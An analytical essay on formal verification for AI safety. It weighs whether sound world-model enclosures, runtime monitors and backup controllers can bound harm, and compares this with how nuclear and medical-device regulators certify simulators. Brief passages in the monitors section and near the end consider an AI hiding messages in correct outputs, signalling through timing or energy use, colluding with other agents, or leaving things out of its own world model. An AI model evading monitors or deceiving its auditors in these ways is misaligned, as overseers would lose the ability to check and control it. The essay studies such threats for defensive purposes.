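A sound interval needs a reason why larger errors cannot happen. An engineer can bound the effect of body heat by the number of people who fit in the room, and the effect of sunlight by the area of the window. Calibration can show how much of that range the errors normally cover, but it can't rule out the rest. A sensible verifier might use the wide physical interval to check that pipes won't burst and the calibrated one to check comfort.

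### Whether useful enclosures exist

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that modellers can do this for the systems that matter. In the passages that Ammann's reply quotes, he argues that proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that guarantees about the world would also require detailed and complete data on its initial conditions. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee about the landing itself or against a short circuit in the computer.

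In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time on the threats themselves. He maintains a widely used software testing tool, so he isn't hostile to formal methods, but in a comment under Ammann's post he called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible.

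Ammann answers that only a deterministic model needs exact initial conditions. The room example supports her, but if the starting temperature could be anywhere from 18 to 20 °C, the fixed heater setting would lose its guarantee at step 3 instead of step 6. The effect of the starting temperature fades over time in the room, but in a system whose deviations double at every step, an uncertainty of 0.01 °C exceeds 2 °C after eight steps, even with a perfect model. Ammann accepts this limit and says that the approach suits domains where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate.

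Her argument that a model can leave out detail and still be good enough is weaker. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most humans. But as she says, that abstraction has no certified error bound. The example is evidence that useful approximations exist, but neither critic denies that, and losing a point in table tennis does no harm.

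Ammann comes closer to a real enclosure with a biological example. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects requires simulating the whole body. Ammann replies that a guarantee needs much less. One could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, as expected of an over-approximation.

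The enclosure may not be sound. It covers only harm that begins when a virus enters a cell through those proteins, so a sequence that codes for a toxin would need a separate check. The prediction that two proteins don't interact also comes from a model, which has its own discrepancy. Hatfield-Dodds mentions that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Ammann's argument reduces an impossible simulation to a long list of smaller questions, but nobody has shown that the list is complete.

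In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, says that a biosafety board, rather than a machine, would decide which DNA sequences to permit. The proof would show only that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The world model then has to describe the synthesis machine and the ways of tampering with it, and engineers can design the machine to fit the model. Chip makers do something similar when they follow design rules that keep their chips within the range where their models hold. This seems to be the best reply from either advocate. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmful, though, and the proof protects only against the machines that carry it.

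Omohundro has also argued, in answer to Dickson, that physicists already have a complete theory of matter at everyday energies. Even if they do, engineers cannot calculate a building's heat loss from particle physics. They measure a coefficient instead, which reintroduces an error that someone has to bound. Known laws help most where they give a bound directly. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a pendulum can swing, no matter how long it runs, and prevents a heater from giving off more energy than it draws.

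The remaining disagreement is about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to help with proofs, but thinks the hardest work is in modelling and specification, and that help from a superintelligence would come too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models, suggest changes and search for counterexamples, while people audit the result. Progress since then supports her view on drafting. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, the best agent found adequate equations for more than half of the hidden systems. But a drafted model isn't necessarily sound, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that the set contains everything, though finding one would disprove it.

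Ammann comes close to conceding Hatfield-Dodds's first point in a 2026 programme thesis, writing that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit. Moving the problem is worthwhile where the assumptions are easier to check than the AI system's behaviour, as they are for a DNA machine with a fixed list. Hatfield-Dodds's second point is too strong as a general statement, because the heated room has a useful enclosure under feedback. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro produced one for a power grid or an epidemic. A commenter who defended the field against Hatfield-Dodds's charge of "vaporware" agreed that it did not yet have compelling demonstrations.

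### Monitors, backups and short horizons

The advocates combine the enclosure with a runtime monitor, which compares each new observation with the set that the model permitted. For the room, the monitor takes the last thermometer reading, adjusts it for heat lost and added, and checks that the new reading is within 0.4 °C of the result. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to a more cautious backup.

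Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the proof about the room depends on an error of at most 0.4 °C per step, and the monitor tests that condition. A steady error of 0.3 °C would not trigger the monitor, but the proof already allows for it.

The interval therefore has to contain the error almost all the time. With a 95% interval, a monitor that checks hourly would raise about 438 false alarms a year.

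Ammann uses a backup controller to answer another of Dickson's objections, that guarantees will cover only short periods. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler baseline controller stands by. The verifier shows only that the baseline controller can recover from the next few states, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. The baseline controller takes over before any step that could lead to a state from which it can't recover.

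Suppose the room's heater can add up to 1.5 °C per step. The advanced controller proposes a setting, and the gatekeeper accepts it if the predicted temperature is between 17.4 and 20.6 °C. The real temperature will then be between 17 and 21 °C. Recovery is hardest at 17 °C, where the room loses 0.81 °C to the outdoors and the model's error could lower the temperature by another 0.4 °C. The backup can offset both by adding 1.21 °C, which is within the heater's limit. The same argument applies at every later step, so checking one step ahead protects the room indefinitely. With the same model and the same error, the fixed setting lost its guarantee after five steps.

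This assumes a perfect thermometer. If each reading can be off by 0.1 °C, the two readings in a comparison can shift the result by nearly 0.2 °C. To avoid false alarms, the engineers have to raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 °C, which lets a real error of up to 0.8 °C pass unnoticed. If the proof must cover errors of that size, the backup needs 1.61 °C of heat at 17 °C, and the heater is no longer strong enough. The engineers could instead lower the threshold to 0.2 °C and accept false alarms.

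How much a monitor helps also depends on how quickly the harm occurs. Suppose someone opens the window, which doubles the heat loss, while the heater stays at 0.9 °C per step. The next reading is 18.1 °C, 0.9 °C below the prediction, so the monitor raises the alarm. With no response, the room would fall below 17 °C at the third step. If the backup switches to full power at once, it only delays this until the eighth step, because the heater cannot keep the room warm enough with the window open in such weather. The delay gives somebody five more steps to close the window.

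The window example also shows a weakness in the architecture. The proof that the backup can always recover assumed an error of at most 0.4 °C, but the alarm went off because the error was larger than that. A backup should therefore depend on weaker assumptions than the controller it replaces. For example, a fuse that cuts the heater's power at 25 °C stops the heating regardless of what the equation leaves out, although it doesn't protect against cold.

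Assumptions about probabilities take much longer to refute. If the proof assumes that the tenants open the window on at most 20% of days but they open it on 30%, a monitor needs about 200 days of records to detect the difference with 5% error rates. For an event as rare as a national blackout, no realistic monitoring period would be long enough.

Some harms are complete before the monitor takes its next reading. If an AI system publishes a password or sells a company's shares, switching to a backup afterward does not undo the damage. In these cases the action has to be checked beforehand, and that check depends entirely on the world model.

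Other harms don't affect the monitored variables. A thermometer, for example, will not detect carbon monoxide. Adding sensors helps with harms that somebody has thought of, but an AI system could also hide a message in an otherwise correct solution. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give or withhold that solution, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where several solutions are correct, the verifier could limit how much information the system can convey by choosing among them.

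One commenter asked how anybody would over-approximate human psychology. Another reconstructed an answer from Ammann's proposal: one could assume that people are safe from any message shorter than *N* bits, and limit the number of uses of the system accordingly. This assumption has the form of a sound enclosure for a human being. But the same commenter pointed out that the system could also signal through its response time or energy use, and that nobody knows a good value for *N*.

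### What the Safeguarded AI programme funds

ARIA's programme is the largest test of this approach run by its advocates. It has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory strand aims to develop a formal language in which modellers can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of domains. The programme lists 22 projects in this strand, 15 active and seven closed. Two have world models in their titles. One represents them as event structures, which describe mathematically which events can cause or exclude each other, and the other builds them from abstractions at several scales.

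The intended output is a dissertation-length definition of the languages, which should handle both continuous and discrete systems. Modellers could then write down an enclosure, and verifiers could check proofs about it. The definition would not establish whether ±0.4 °C is the right interval for a particular building. Ammann also wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions in a model, and run-time monitors that compare the model with incoming observations.

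When it shifted towards cybersecurity, Ammann's programme dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications such as energy networks, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Even for infrastructure, the emphasis is on software. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems now depend on.

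Ammann's current call for proposals, open since September 2026, asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. A separate red team will attack each verified system. Here the threat model serves as the world model, so a successful attack from outside it would show something the enclosing set left out. This approach has a good precedent in an earlier American defence programme, where, according to Ammann, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

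A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has produced the clearest result so far on modelling a physical domain. After interviewing more than 80 people in the industry, the team built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. It is now building and testing applications with industrial partners. Ammann's programme gives no figure for how far the models depart from real supply chains.

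## Where regulators accept calibrated simulators, and how open-ended world models differ

Regulators of nuclear reactors and medical devices ask how far a simulator departs from reality before they let anyone rely on it. Their practice shows what it can mean to certify a model known to be imperfect.

### Loss-of-coolant accidents

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, and an emergency system has to replace it before the fuel overheats. US rules require the calculated temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, to stay at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Engineers calculate this temperature with a simulator rather than breaking a pipe in a working reactor to measure it.

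In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), prescribed pessimistic assumptions for these calculations. Later research showed that real temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones, and that these assumptions were restricting how some plants could operate. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted "best-estimate" calculations, which aim to be realistic, if the applicant quantifies their uncertainty. According to the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the model should predict the average of the experimental data instead of a pessimistic bound, and if it leaves out a phenomenon, the applicant should normally count the effect as part of the model's uncertainty. This serves much the same purpose as a discrepancy term, though it doesn't require a Gaussian process.

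The evidence comes from separate-effects tests, which examine one phenomenon at a time, such as heat transfer from a hot rod to steam, and integral tests, which reproduce a whole accident. Integral tests use a facility that is usually much smaller than a reactor, with electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), which instructs the agency's own reviewers, requires both kinds of test. It also requires a scaling analysis, which uses dimensionless ratios to check whether results from the small facility apply to the large plant. If a simulator can't handle the change of scale and its predictions err on the unsafe side, the NRC rejects it.

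The simulator's equations make this kind of review possible. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy holds in any reactor, but the simulator also needs approximate formulas for quantities such as the heat flowing from metal to water. Reviewers check that each formula is valid over the full range of conditions in the accident. For example, Newton's law of cooling becomes inadequate once radiation carries much of the heat, although energy is still conserved. Oliver and colleagues recommended separating reliable theory from doubtful formulas in this way when extrapolating.

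Reviewers also compare every important measurement with the simulator's output, because two errors can cancel. The NRC cites a case in which a simulator predicted peak cladding temperatures well but got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. In a full-size reactor, the errors might no longer cancel.

### What 59 runs can establish

The applicant then has to show a "high probability" that the cladding stays within its limit. NRC staff accept a 95% probability, a level they chose mainly for consistency with other thermal calculations. Their 1989 method doesn't require a separate confidence level. Engineers now commonly use the stricter 95/95 criterion, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible outcomes stay within the limit.

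To apply it, an engineer gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value for each at random, runs the simulator and repeats. Wilks' formula, which *Rank statistics and bootstrap* describes as the standard approach, tells her how many runs she needs. Let *t* be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The chance that *n* runs all stay below *t* is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, so the hottest run reaches at least *t* with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>:

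$$1-0.95^{58}\approx 0.949, \qquad 1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.952$$

The smallest sufficient number of runs is therefore 59. If the hottest of the 59 stays below 2,200 °F, the criterion is met, regardless of the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the output distribution. This again follows the rule of three, since 3/59 is about 5%.

But these runs sample the model, not the reactor. Suppose the simulator omits an effect that would make the real cladding 200 °F hotter, and the hottest of the 59 runs reaches 2,100 °F. The 95/95 statement about the simulator is correct, but the real cladding would reach 2,300 °F under the same conditions. *Rank statistics and bootstrap* proposes using today's cheaper computing for more runs. That makes the estimate of the model's 95th percentile more precise, but it wouldn't reveal or correct the 200 °F error.

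*Non-Parametric Order Statistics* defends such methods as a robust way to assure nuclear safety "even when relying on simulated results". This is reasonable if the input distributions also allow for the simulator's own errors, for example by multiplying a heat-transfer formula by a random factor. In *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*, Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) report that nuclear analysts have mostly relied on expert opinion to choose the distributions of such factors, and criticise this as subjective and lacking in mathematical rigour.

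Wu and colleagues instead estimate the input distributions from experiments, using a discrepancy term like Kennedy and O'Hagan's to improve the estimates. They designed their method to avoid extrapolating the estimated discrepancy to the conditions of the final prediction, so they don't rely on it to bound the simulator's error in a full-size reactor.

The 95% probability for a nuclear reactor applies only once the pipe has broken. If a plant had such a break once in 100,000 years, a 5% chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it once in two million years. Even then, the containment building would still stand between the damaged fuel and the public. An AI agent that relies on its world model for every action has no rare initiating event to reduce the risk. If it takes 10,000 actions a year and the model's error exceeds its bound in 5% of them, the bound fails 500 times a year.

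The simulator also doesn't cover much of the human part of the problem, which training, procedures and spare equipment have to deal with. For small pipe breaks, the NRC says that uncertainties in the calculation matter much less than whether the operators recognise the accident and use the right equipment.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would give applicants more choice of methods. According to NRC slides, best-estimate results would be acceptable for some events if the applicant also evaluates "key uncertainties and cliff-edge effects". A cliff-edge effect occurs when a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse, as when the heat pump in the earlier example shuts down at −10 °C. A smooth discrepancy prior would miss such an effect, so the applicant would have to look for it separately.

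### Insulin controllers and virtual patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable procedure for medical devices. Its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) draws on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). A manufacturer first states the question of interest (the decision the model should inform) and the context of use (the model's exact role in that decision). It then assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A model that replaces a clinical trial therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that helps engineers choose which prototype to test.

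The manufacturer has to show that the program solves its equations correctly and that its output agrees with experiments. They also have to assess applicability, meaning how relevant those experiments are to the context of use. For example, even if a simulated heart valve matched bench tests in water perfectly, the manufacturer would still have to explain why this is good evidence about a valve in a patient's heart.

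The best-known example of a simulator replacing experiments is a model of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in testing certain insulin treatments, including automated controllers. These controllers choose a patient's insulin dose from a sensor's glucose readings, and an overdose can cause unconsciousness or death. The simulator has equations for how glucose enters the blood after a meal and how insulin removes it. The accepted version had 300 virtual patients, each with their own parameter values. A developer connects her controller to each of them, simulates meals and checks how often glucose falls too low.

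The simulator is used only to decide whether a controller is safe enough to try in people under close supervision. It only had to be an adequate replacement for animals, whose metabolism differs from a human's. The early version assumed that a patient responds to insulin the same way all day, and researchers added daily variation only later. This error was tolerable partly because controllers still had to pass through supervised human trials before ordinary use. Like the 59 reactor runs, the 300 virtual patients are only a sample from the model. If none of them has a dangerous episode, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the proportion of similar patients who would have one, but real patients may differ.

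The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. A learned black-box simulator, which is level 1 on the scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would be outside its scope. But the FDA doesn't reject all learned models. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions also starts from a question of interest, a context of use and an assessment of model risk.

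### The conditions for accepting a simulator

Neither regulator approves a simulator for every purpose. An applicant to the NRC must name the accidents and plant configurations for which she will use the simulator, even if it can simulate many accidents in many plants. Such a general-purpose simulator also needs a stated range in which it applies. Experiments have to cover that range, and known physics or physiology has to connect those experiments to cases that nobody can test. The remaining uncertainty must be smaller than the safety margin in the design.

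People who did not build the model then review the conditions under which it applies. The NRC wants documentation that a qualified engineer can understand without asking its author, and its reviewers may run their own calculations. They also expect every test to use the same frozen version, because even small changes can have unintended effects. A world model that keeps learning during deployment would meet this requirement only if its developers repeated the tests after each update.

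These conditions distinguish sharply between three possible world models:

| Condition | Controller of a power grid or chemical process | Autonomous vehicle among people | AI agent acting across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated question of interest | Met: do frequency, voltage or temperature stay within limits after named faults? | Met for named traffic scenarios | Fails: "no serious harm" doesn't specify what to measure |
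| Bounded validation domain | Met for equipment, fails for markets and attackers | Partly met: speed, road type and weather have limits, but people's reactions don't | Fails: the agent can enter new situations and create others |
| Relevant experiments | Mostly met: component tests and records of past faults | Partly met: track tests and driving records, until drivers change their behaviour | Fails: no small economy responds as the real one would |
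| Known physics or physiology | Met for circuits, heat and most reactions | Met for the vehicle, fails for people | Fails, except for parts such as software |
| Safety margin | Met: reserve power, pressure limits | Met at a cost: lower speed, greater distance | Fails: many kinds of harm have no common scale |
| Human review of where the model applies | Met for written equations | Fails for learned perception | Fails: nobody can describe the range to be reviewed |

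The grid or process controller is closest to the cases that regulators already accept. Li and Xiong's successful prediction for heated mirrors is further evidence that calibration can extend a physical model somewhat beyond its data. The conditions fail where the outcome depends on electricity traders or attackers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows a system to combine strong models of its engineering with weaker models of people. For example, engineers could prove that the grid stays stable for any bids traders make within limits that the market operator enforces. This proof would cover blackouts but not electricity prices.

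For an autonomous vehicle, the same paper proposes a set of traffic scenarios as the world model and a "rulebook", in which some rules take priority over others, as the specification. The vehicle would need to detect when it has left those scenarios, and outside them it would have to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules. Zou points out that a vehicle validated under certain conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold and, if they don't, assess how that affects safety.

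The people around the vehicle are harder to model than the vehicle. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both interpretable and highly accurate, since a model with both properties would amount to artificial general intelligence. It suggests instead listing possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for every listed behaviour.

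This can be sound but very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian stands two metres from the car's path and may run into it at 3 m/s at any moment. She could reach it in two thirds of a second. If the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it is certain to stop by then only if it is travelling at 12 km/h or less. A car that had to pass every pedestrian at that speed would be of little use in a city. Developers can allow higher speeds by assuming that people on the pavement rarely run into the road without warning, but they then need evidence about how people behave.

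The car also has to detect the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a safety system with its own, simpler model of the surroundings. If the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the safety system could change lanes in case the object is something harder. A simple emergency brake remains as a last resort. Nobody can assure the learned safety system to the same standard as the brake, but the safety system only has to reduce how often the car needs emergency braking. This makes it possible to certify the brake for a narrow purpose without certifying the vehicle's whole world model.

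An AI agent acting across the economy fails every condition, at least when its scope is unrestricted. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers of general-purpose AI don't know where people will deploy it, so they can't anticipate the specific hazards. Listing all possible human behaviour doesn't help much, because if millions of people may react in any way, almost every action could lead to harm and the verifier would reject nearly everything.

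A developer can narrow the question by restricting what an agent can do. For example, if a payment system enforces a limit of £500 a day and allows payments only to approved suppliers, the agent can't lose more than £500 a day in direct payments. Engineers could model and test the payment system. But the guarantee would not cover what happens to prices or jobs when a million companies use such agents.

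### Does dangerous AI imply an accurate world model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. It notes that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that very reliably carries out complicated plans, and argues that if AI can be powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

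This is a good reply to someone who fears such a system and also believes that the world is too chaotic to predict. But a plan can succeed with a much less accurate model than a safety proof needs. A controller that reads a thermometer can hold a room near 19 °C with a poor estimate of the room's heat loss, because it corrects itself at every step. Similarly, an AI system trying to make money can try several schemes and abandon those that fail. It also only needs to predict whether a plan will achieve its goal, while a safety proof has to cover side effects, such as the carbon monoxide from the heater with the blocked flue.

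A defender of the argument could say that the verifier has similar freedom, since it can reject any action whose effects the world model can't predict. But to do this, the verifier needs evidence of where the model is accurate, and the mere existence of an accurate model doesn't provide that evidence.

If the accurate model is implicit in the AI system's neural network, auditors can't read it directly, so they might ask the system to write it down. But the safety of that same system is in question, and it might leave something out, deliberately or not. AI agents are also unreliable judges of their own models, as the benchmark by Ji and colleagues showed. The auditors would therefore have to test the written model like any other, with the same shortage of data about situations that haven't happened yet.

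The AI system's record of successful plans isn't enough either. The NRC normally treats even data from real plants as only supporting evidence, because a plant's instruments rarely measure enough to test the individual parts of a simulator. Similarly, a history of profitable trades would be little evidence of whether an agent's model of the economy predicts harm correctly.

Developers want the guarantee before they deploy a dangerously capable system, but the argument implies only that an accurate model is possible once such a system exists. They might have to run the system in containment to get the model, and they would need some other reason to trust the containment. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents caused by less capable systems. A grid controller with a poor world model can cause a blackout even if it can't plan anything complicated.

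### Are explicit assumptions an advantage?

The paper also argues that the objection would count against every approach to AI safety, because any strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. The paper concludes that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

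The premise is correct. For example, a developer who relies on testing assumes that deployment will resemble the tests. But strategies differ in how many assumptions they need and how doubtful those assumptions are. Using a fuse to cut a heater's power at 25 °C assumes that the fuse works, while a proof about the room's temperature also needs assumptions about the weather, the windows and the walls. If the description of the fuse counts as a small world model, then every reason for thinking a system safe includes a world model. The conclusion is then true almost by definition, but it is no reason to build a large model of the economy rather than a small one of a fuse.

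An advantage of explicit assumptions, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that regulators and the public can challenge them, as they do in other safety-critical industries. The history of the reactor rules supports this. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote down its pessimistic assumptions in 1974, so researchers could measure how pessimistic they were and justify replacing them. Researchers would not have known what to test if the assumptions had been implicit in a neural network's training data.

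This also lets developers add up the risks. If a world model depends on 200 assumptions and each has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 20%. If nobody can give a figure for one of them, such as the assumption that AI agents from different companies won't collude, the total has no useful bound. The developer can still claim that the probability of harm is below a certain level if the agents don't collude. Investigators can use this conditional claim to see where they need more evidence, but it isn't a quantitative guarantee about the world. It could also mislead people if they remember the number and forget the condition, or if an important assumption is missing from the list.

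An unbounded assumption is most useful when someone can enforce it. The NRC bases many of the starting conditions in its accident calculations on a plant's technical specifications, which are limits the operator must observe. The simulator then doesn't have to predict whether the operator will choose to run the plant outside those limits, because the licence forbids it. AI developers could similarly limit an agent's spending, its access to other systems or the number of copies running at once, but they can't limit how everyone else in the economy responds.
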